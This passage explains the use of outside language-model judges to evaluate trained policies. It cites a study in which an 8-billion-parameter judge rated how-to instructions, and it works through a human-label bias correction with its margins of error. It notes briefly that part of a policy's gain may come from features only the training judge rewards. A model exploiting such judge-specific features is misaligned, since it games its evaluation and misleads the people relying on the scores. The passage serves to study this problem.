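Language models from outside the training loop are a cheaper option. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to check how-to instructions for errors that would stop the user from reaching the goal. It agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time. Training three models against this judge raised its rating of each model's instructions by more than 10 points, without systematic losses on 12 standard benchmarks. A gain of 13.2 points on the training judge was about 9.2 points on two other judges, so roughly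 70% of it carried over. The other 4 points may come from features that only the training judge rewards, although gains can also differ because some judges are stricter than others.

If the outside judges share a weakness with the training judge, agreement between them doesn't help. A team can correct for this by having an outside judge label thousands of the trained policy's outputs and humans label 400 of them. The team takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) on those 400. This removes the judge's bias relative to the human labels. But if the judge agrees with humans on 80% of outputs, the margin of error is still up to 4.4 points, compared with at most 4.9 for the 400 human labels alone. The judge would have to agree with humans on 97% of outputs to bring the margin down to 1.7 points.
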